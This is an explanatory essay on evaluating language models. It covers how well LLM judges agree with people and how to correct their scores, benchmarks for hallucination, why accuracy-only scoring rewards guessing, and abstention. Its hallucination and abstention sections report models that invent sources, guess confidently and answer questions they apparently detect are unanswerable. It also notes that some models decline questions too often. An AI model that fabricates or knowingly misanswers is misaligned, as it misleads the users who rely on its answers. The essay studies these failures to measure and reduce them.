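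How closely model judges agree with people depends heavily on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on questions about culture. On how well an answer did the task, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, which is 88% of the 0.47 correlation between people. On two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% of the correlation between people. In *PRIMEAPE*, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of human verdicts, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0%. The gap was small because people often declared ties and the judges seldom did. Only one person labelled each pair, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed.

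### Correcting a judge with human grades

Even a fairly good judge distorts scores. Suppose the company's judge passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If 70% of a model's replies are good, the judge passes 0.9 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 69%. If 50% of an older model's replies are good, the judge passes 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50%, or 55%. The judge's errors shrink a real gap of 20 points to 14, so the company needs about twice as many replies to detect it.

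Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing this distortion with a formula from medical testing. If p is the share of replies that the judge passes, the true pass rate is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1),

where q₁ is the share of good replies that the judge passes and q₀ the share of bad replies that it fails. For the newer model, this gives (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 70%. To estimate q₁ and q₀, staff grade a small sample of the same replies. In one of the researchers' examples, about 200 human grades are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide, if the judge grades a very large number of answers.

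Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies chance errors. Suppose staff grade 200 random replies from the newer model, and the judge grades those and 800 more. The corrected score has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 6.4 for a simple average of the 200 staff grades. Unlike the simple average, though, the formula still works if the share of good replies differs between the staff-graded sample and the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

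If staff grade a random sample of the test itself, another method makes better use of their grades. It adds the average difference between the two grades (staff minus judge) on those 200 replies to the judge's average on the other 800. A weighted average of this result and the staff average reduces the margin of error to about 5 points.

Either way, the company should have staff grade replies from each model it compares. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when testers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Judge quality, measured as q₁ + q₀ − 1 (0 for a useless judge, 1 for a perfect one), varied greatly with the model being graded. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.09 for answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Reusing the error rates could even make the worse model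 look better, with a confidence interval that ruled out the correct ranking.

### How much human grading a judge can save

Testers most want to use judges on new models, which may be better than the judge. A weaker judge may mark a correct answer wrong because it would have got the question wrong itself. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU questions, to grade the ten leading models on that exam. The ranking was very different from the correct one.

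They then asked how much human grading a judge can save after the best possible correction. Even if the judge marks unlimited answers, combining its marks with n human grades is equivalent to having at most n/(1 − ρ²) human grades alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and human marks. For the company's newer model, ρ² is 0.48, so 200 staff grades become equivalent to at most about 385. If the judge agrees with human marks no more often than the tested model is right, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human grades.

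High agreement with people isn't enough to make a judge useful. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's marks match people's on 900 of the 1,000. The judge might accept 50 of the 100 wrong answers and reject 50 right ones. Half of the answers it rejects are then right, so its marks are a poor guide to where the model fails. Here ρ² is only 0.2, and adding the judge's marks to 200 human grades gives an estimate about as precise as 250 human grades alone.

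The proof assumes that people and the judge both mark answers as right or wrong, that people grade a random sample, and that the judge agrees with them at least half the time. It covers every correction that uses only these marks, without modelling which questions are hard, and gives the right score on average. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit only for the weighted method described above. In their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the gain from right-or-wrong marks was less than twofold except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

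The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than answering. A judge that has the correct answers can agree with people 95% of the time when grading a model that gets only 40% of a hard exam right. Money spent on reference answers and task-specific rubrics may therefore save more human grading than a better statistical correction.

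## How do researchers test for hallucination?

Unlike the company's classifier, which can only pick a wrong label, a general model can make things up. It writes one token at a time, and each token only has to be a probable continuation of the text so far. When a customer wants to return shoes, the model might write, "Under section 4.2 of our returns policy, you have 60 days." If the policy allows 30 days and has no section 4.2, the reply gives a false deadline and cites an invented source. Such replies often mention a section, so a section number is a probable continuation whether or not the section exists.

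### Supplied text and the world

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucination to three kinds of system that predate chatbots. Programs that turned data tables into prose wrote fluent sentences that did not match the tables, translation systems added plausible content with no basis in the original, and summarisers did the same with documents. In each case, researchers could check the output against the input.

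A text can be faithful to its source and still be false. If a company's policy document is out of date, a summary that repeats an outdated deadline from it is faithful but wrong. If a model adds the company's correct phone number from its training data, that detail is true, but the document does not support it.

Chatbots often answer questions without being given a document to draw on. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes *in-context* hallucination, which the supplied text does not support, from *in-parameter* hallucination, which the model's stored knowledge does not support. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data behind that knowledge, so they usually check answers against facts about the world.

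Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues leave out faulty reasoning, such as a wrong sum, and errors that a model learned from outdated training data. Hu and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any fluent output that is false, unsupported or unfaithful to its context.

### Short factual questions

TruthfulQA, an early test from Lin, Hilton and Evans, contains questions that many people answer wrongly because they believe a misconception. It measures whether a model repeats falsehoods that are common in human writing. A model that repeats none of these can still make up other falsehoods, such as the title of a research paper that doesn't exist.

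SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, covers a wider range of facts. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time, and a model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Web search makes the test much easier. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and search scored 95.1%. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so that score leaves almost no room for improvement.

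The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built a harder test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and programming. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Models take the test without documents or search tools, and are told in the prompt that declining to answer is better than being wrong.

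Another model gives each reply one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that admits uncertainty and gives no number counts as not attempted. If a model has c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a unattempted answers, then

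accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a) and hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers, and unanswered questions. It excludes questions the model got right.

This makes the rate easy to misread. An earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis standings ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, and the newsletter karozieminski reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 43%).

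A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had a rate of only 26% on the same version of the test, but it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly and 16% correctly. When it gave a definite answer, that answer was more likely to be wrong than one from GPT-5.5.

### The standings in November 2026

Version 1.1 of the test, launched in October 2026, keeps the same definition of the hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm cut the question set to 3,000 by removing questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published. The firm also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and chose a new grading model. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

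In November, Voss reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, 2026). This is consistent with the 4% that Artificial Analysis lists for Carbon at its medium reasoning setting, the lowest rate of any model. At the high setting, Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% and its accuracy was 58%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon's hallucination rate should therefore be quoted with the reasoning setting.

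Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. The table gives published accuracy and hallucination rates where available, and the other figures are calculated from the published scores.

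| Model and setting | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1.1 | about 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
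| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

The last column covers only answers graded fully right or wrong. It comes closest to what a user wants to know on receiving an answer, and it ranks the two Gemini models as the most reliable in the table. Fable 5.2 gives many more right answers, but also more wrong ones. The company might prefer a Gemini model if staff can take over the unanswered questions, and Fable 5.2 otherwise.

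Very small models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B came third, with 8%, and another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first with 1% in an earlier edition of the standings from Artificial Analysis. A model that knows very little can get a low rate by declining most questions. Jackson and colleagues note that declining every question would have placed a model fourth of 36 on the original net score.

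All these percentages come from unusually hard questions that models had to answer from memory, so they do not measure how often the same models make things up in ordinary use.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

A long reply may be partly true, so a single grade loses information. "Your parcel left our depot on Monday and will arrive on Friday" contains two claims, and one may be right and the other wrong. FActScore (2023) splits a long answer into individual claims and reports the share that a reference source supports. Its original test checked biographies against Wikipedia.

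Wikipedia does not cover every topic, so a later method, SAFE, uses web search. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model extracts the claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. For each claim, the model writes a search query, reads the results and searches again, for five searches in total. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE checks claims against only the short snippets that a search engine returns. It may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it. A model can also raise its share of supported claims by writing less and stating only obvious facts, so many such tests also measure how much of the relevant information an answer includes.

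SAFE was introduced with LongFact, a test whose topics are well documented online. OpenAI's GPT-5 models got only about 1% of their claims wrong on LongFact, even without web search, so the test is now too easy to be informative for these models.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

The company could also put its returns policy in the prompt and tell the model to use nothing else. A judge would then check each claim in the reply against the policy. This is easier than checking claims against the web, because the policy is short and contains everything the reply is allowed to rely on.

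Fan and colleagues object that such tests partly measure whether a model follows instructions. A model that adds a true fact from memory has disobeyed the prompt but has not necessarily made anything up. This objection matters for research into why models hallucinate, but it matters less to the company, which does not want its model to promise anything outside the policy.

Faithfulness to a supplied text and factual memory are separate abilities. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports results for three models on a suite that tests both. On questions answered from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. When answering from a supplied text, they scored 69.0%, 69.6% and 62.1%, a much smaller gap. Subtracting these accuracy scores from 100% does not give hallucination rates, because a model may also lose points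 by declining to answer.

Newer tests apply the same check to professional work. In the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, an agent prepares documents for 120 private tasks, and three judges grade the results. Since version 1.1, the judges have also compared each document with the source files, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. This rule is sensible because a single invented clause can make an otherwise good legal document unusable.

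### Conversations with checked citations

HalluHard tests longer exchanges, in which a model's early mistakes can affect its later answers. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation. The second model does this twice, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

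Except in programming, the judge checks up to five claims per answer. It searches for the cited source, opens the full text where it can, including PDF files, and selects the most relevant passages. It counts the claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. For example, one answer correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the answers to those questions should not change over time. SAFE might have missed this error if the search snippets left out the relevant passage.

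The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail the check. For programming, the judge looks for packages, functions and function arguments that do not exist, and an answer containing even one counts as a hallucination. The published rate is an equally weighted average across the four subjects, so it combines a share of claims with a share of whole answers.

To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours grading more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. The judge is somewhat less reliable on the second, harder decision, and the sample is too small to show whether it grades all models alike.

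Fan and colleagues ran two of the models both with and without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
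| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search cut Claude's average hallucination rate in half and GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, with the largest reductions on research and medicine. The small increases for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Claude on programming could be due to chance.

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims whose cited source failed the judge's check fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, while the share that the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from search results, so they could find the right paper without being able to read the details they attributed to it.

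On HalluHard, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, so a high rate does not mean that most of a model's statements are false. Citing a source that does not support the statement is still a serious fault when a lawyer or doctor relies on the citation.

On the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on, and models later repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from their first answers. In programming, rates fell, probably because follow-up questions tended to concern one narrow problem.

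Reasoning helped some models, but more reasoning did not always help more. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. Fan and colleagues point out that models with more reasoning wrote longer answers with more claims and sources, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

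### Why published rates differ so much

GPT-5's hallucination rate can be 1%, 65% or 81%, depending on the test. The settings differed slightly, but the tests also counted different things.

| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Out of what | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | A wrong claim in a long answer | All factual claims | About 1% (GPT-5 models, no search) |
| HalluHard | A claim with a missing or unsupportive source; in code, a whole answer with an invented element | Checkable claims; in code, all answers | 64.8% (with reasoning, no search) |
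| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | A wrong short answer | Questions not answered correctly | 81% (high reasoning) |

GPT-5 answers about 49% of all questions on AA-Omniscience incorrectly. That figure is still not comparable to the 1% on LongFact, because AA-Omniscience's questions are much harder.

The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's on AA-Omniscience but higher on HalluHard, 79.5% compared with 64.8%. Fan and colleagues found that models decline to answer far more often on short questions than in long answers. A model that avoids errors by declining loses much of that advantage when it must write several paragraphs with citations.

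GPT-5.5's hallucination rate varies just as widely between tests. It is 17.1% on the hard part of *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against an artificial world whose facts the testers control, and 86% on AA-Omniscience. Rates are comparable only between models that took the same version of the same test, with the same tools and known reasoning settings.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

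Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model lacked the fact or had it and failed to use it. Fan and colleagues explored the first possibility with 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented. The researchers suggest that models guess more often about obscure items because these leave some trace in the training data, whereas invented ones leave none.

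Hu and colleagues tested the second possibility in July 2026 with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model must choose between the two names without web search. Separate questions, called probes, ask about the deciding fact for each scientist. If a model answers both probes correctly but still chooses the wrong name, it probably had the knowledge but did not apply it.

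Models often chose the wrong scientist even though they had answered both probes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low reasoning chose the wrong scientist in 699 cases (23.9%), and it had answered both probes correctly in 61% of those. Across four model families, each tested at two reasoning settings, models had answered both probes correctly in 36% to 80% of errors and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%. Some correct probe answers may have been lucky guesses, so these figures may somewhat overstate how much the models knew.

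More reasoning reduced Claude's errors to 182. Errors with two correct probes fell 84%, from about 424 to 66, while the rest fell 58%. This pattern would make sense if extra reasoning mainly helps a model apply facts it already has. But extra reasoning helped GPT-5.2 only slightly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made a few more errors with it. Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low error rate of about 3% is not comparable with the other models' rates.

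When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. Supplying the relevant text therefore helped even when a model already had the facts.

They also tested whether software could spot these errors, using answers from a small Llama model. Some methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers. When given a right and a wrong answer, these methods rated the wrong one as more suspicious only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A method that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles picked out the wrong one 98.7% of the time.

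Models can still answer wrongly when the prompt supplies the relevant fact. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday problems in which the prompt contains the deciding information but an obvious association suggests the wrong choice. In the example that motivated these problems, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates across the problems ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's model without reasoning.

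Whether these errors are hallucinations depends on the definition. A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash has not invented anything, and Fan and colleagues would probably call this faulty reasoning. The scientist questions offer only two names, so a model, like the company's classifier, can choose wrongly but has little opportunity to invent a source. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover invention caused by missing knowledge.

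The company can still use the method. If its model promises a customer a refund the rules do not allow, staff can ask the model separately what the rule is. If it cannot state the rule correctly, they should add the rule to the prompt. If it can, they can test both adding the rule anyway and giving the model more time to reason, using similar messages.

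## Do accuracy scores reward guessing?

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes, and the company has not given its model the rule. The model could answer "I don't know" or give a likely deadline. On a test that counts only right answers, "I don't know" always scores zero, while a guess sometimes scores a point. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a main reason why models still hallucinate. In their account, pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and accuracy scores then discourage developers from removing them. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, seven months after a first version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

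### Errors from pretraining

The argument about pretraining rests on a link between writing text and classifying it. Take a set of plausible texts, some valid and some containing errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. Build a test set in which half the items are typical valid texts and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can classify these items: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

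err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own output that contains errors, and err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of erroneous ones, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more erroneous texts than valid ones. δ is the difference between how often the model's own texts exceed the cut-off and how often real texts do. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

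The factor of 2 comes from the way the test set is built. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set. If the classifier wrongly accepts an error, the model must produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test set. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. But with a small δ, the model produces low-probability texts about as often as they occur in reality, so the rest of its low-probability output must be errors.

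If the training data never mention a person's birthday, for example, a classifier can't tell the one correct date from the 364 wrong ones. It therefore mislabels about half the test items, so the bound is close to 100%, and a pretrained model that names a date will almost always be wrong. Misspellings, by contrast, are rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts the training data leave out using a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample that occurs exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be new. For facts without a pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should therefore be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The proof allows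 the model to memorise every birthday it saw once, because their share is used only to estimate how many others it never saw.

The full bound subtracts δ, a small term that depends on the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples, the last term is about 12 percentage points, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the term falls to about 1.5 points. The bound cannot be much higher, because the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a simple procedure that errs at about this rate. It memorises every answer it has seen and chooses at random for the rest.

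These results apply to models that have only been pretrained. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it has a large δ. The result on single appearances also does not explain some hallucinations. Most publications appear many times in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

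### Why guessing never loses

Post-training could teach a model to *abstain* (decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"), but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

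Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points because it does not help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. The sample is small, but it includes many of the benchmarks that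 developers report when they release a model.

### A penalty sets a threshold

The standard remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, answering with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 1, as in the net score on AA-Omniscience, a model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the best policy is always to guess.

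Single-task systems have long used the same rule, under the name *reject option*. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The company's engineers can have software pass a message to staff whenever the classifier's most probable label has a probability below 75%. They choose the threshold, and the software always applies it. This works well only if the probabilities are accurate, but the classifier does not need the threshold as an input.

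A general model that answers in free text usually has to decide for itself when to abstain, and on most tests that penalise errors, the prompt doesn't include the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an *open rubric*. Some human exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted marks for errors and explained this in the instructions.

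### The experiment with stated penalties

They tested the proposal in February 2026 with four leading models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered either directly or with a consistency check. For the check, the model wrote two independent answers and judged whether they agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

The researchers ran the questions once without a scoring rule and then with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They described each penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 became 75% credit. The table gives the average score per question for the two lower penalties, first without the check and then with it. For the "unstated" columns, they applied the penalty without telling the model.

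| Model | Unstated, no penalty | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

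The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, by 3 to 13 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, although it reduced errors. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

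The gain at a penalty of zero is less meaningful than it looks. Abstaining cannot help there, so the researchers changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers. A tester could do the same on an ordinary accuracy test without stating any rule. The check also requires the model to produce two answers and compare them, and the researchers did not adjust for the extra computation.

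Stating the rule raised scores even without the check. At a penalty of 1, the gains ranged from 3 points (Gemini 3 Pro) to 20 points (Grok 4). With no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% because it guessed at questions it had been declining. GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, once the prompt told both to guess. An accuracy score without a stated rule can therefore understate how many questions a cautious model could answer correctly.

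### Does benchmark scoring cause the guessing?

Neither the proof about guessing nor the experiment shows that benchmarks made the tested models guess, because the proof describes a test-taker that tries to maximise its score and the experiment compares finished models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) acknowledges that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks can influence guessing only through developers, who use scores to choose training data, methods and models.

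*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) provides the closest evidence on whether scoring causes guessing. The study used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model on logic puzzles. Every copy could reply "I don't know" for a reward of zero. The training runs differed almost only in the penalty for a wrong answer.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether.

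The pattern was similar but weaker for a larger model on competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell by about one percentage point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer about a third of the problems.

These results show that rewarding only right answers in training makes a model guess, but not that public leaderboards lead developers to choose such rewards. Developers can also train models to abstain even while most benchmarks favour guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon seldom gives a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience. Customer complaints or tests that penalise errors may have encouraged this caution. There is good evidence that accuracy scores fail to discourage guessing, but the claim that they help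 cause it is still a plausible inference.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A stated penalty is useful only if the model acts on it. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, though not nearly enough. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 about penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, and saw almost no response. On tests of school mathematics, medicine and advanced science, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The questions may explain part of the difference, since models might detect a gap in their knowledge of obscure facts more easily than an error in their reasoning.

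A model may abstain often without adjusting to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

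Such a model could fail because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it does not compare that chance with the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a penalty gives a model an incentive but not knowledge of its true chance of success. Moon tried to separate the two problems by giving the models the probability that their answer was correct. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. The separation is imperfect because some models partly relied on their own estimate instead of the supplied one. Leading models may also do better than this average.

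Training one model to follow any threshold is also difficult. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in the prompt, the model responded only weakly to it. Models trained for a single penalty did better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) mentions a proposed explanation that one model has too little capacity to perform well at every penalty.

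The company can avoid the problem by returning to the reject option and applying the threshold outside the model. Moon had the models answer every question, then asked them in a separate chat whether the answer was correct. Software used labelled examples to convert each response into a probability that the answer was correct, and kept only answers above the threshold. It kept 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the labelled examples have to resemble the real questions. When they came from a different set of questions, the method scored worse than never answering at the 75% threshold. The company should therefore draw its labelled examples from its own customers' questions.

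### Questions that nobody could answer

SimpleQA's questions all have answers. Customers also ask questions that no one could answer as written, such as "When will my parcel arrive?" without an order number. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable ones include questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or leave out a necessary detail. For example, one asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

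The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science questions by deleting the information before the final question. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. A small model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, here the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

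Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. Two models with extra training in reasoning had 24% lower recall on average than the models they were built from, and their recall was lower even in mathematics and science. Their reasoning often included doubts or a made-up version of the missing detail before ending in a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain improved recall.

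Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a series of open models saved after each stage of post-training. Recall generally rose in the earlier stages, except on questions with missing details. It fell after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This agrees with the experiments on penalties, although the training data also changed between stages. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe current ones.

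Later work suggests that models often detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports this for reasoning models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the strongest tendency to answer with the strongest tendency to abstain in ten small open models, just before they wrote their first word. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

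### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that declines every question never hallucinates and has perfect recall on AbstentionBench, but it is useless. Testers must also measure how often a model abstains when it should have answered. Kirichenko and colleagues measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal signals to decide when to abstain. The classifier made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own, and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

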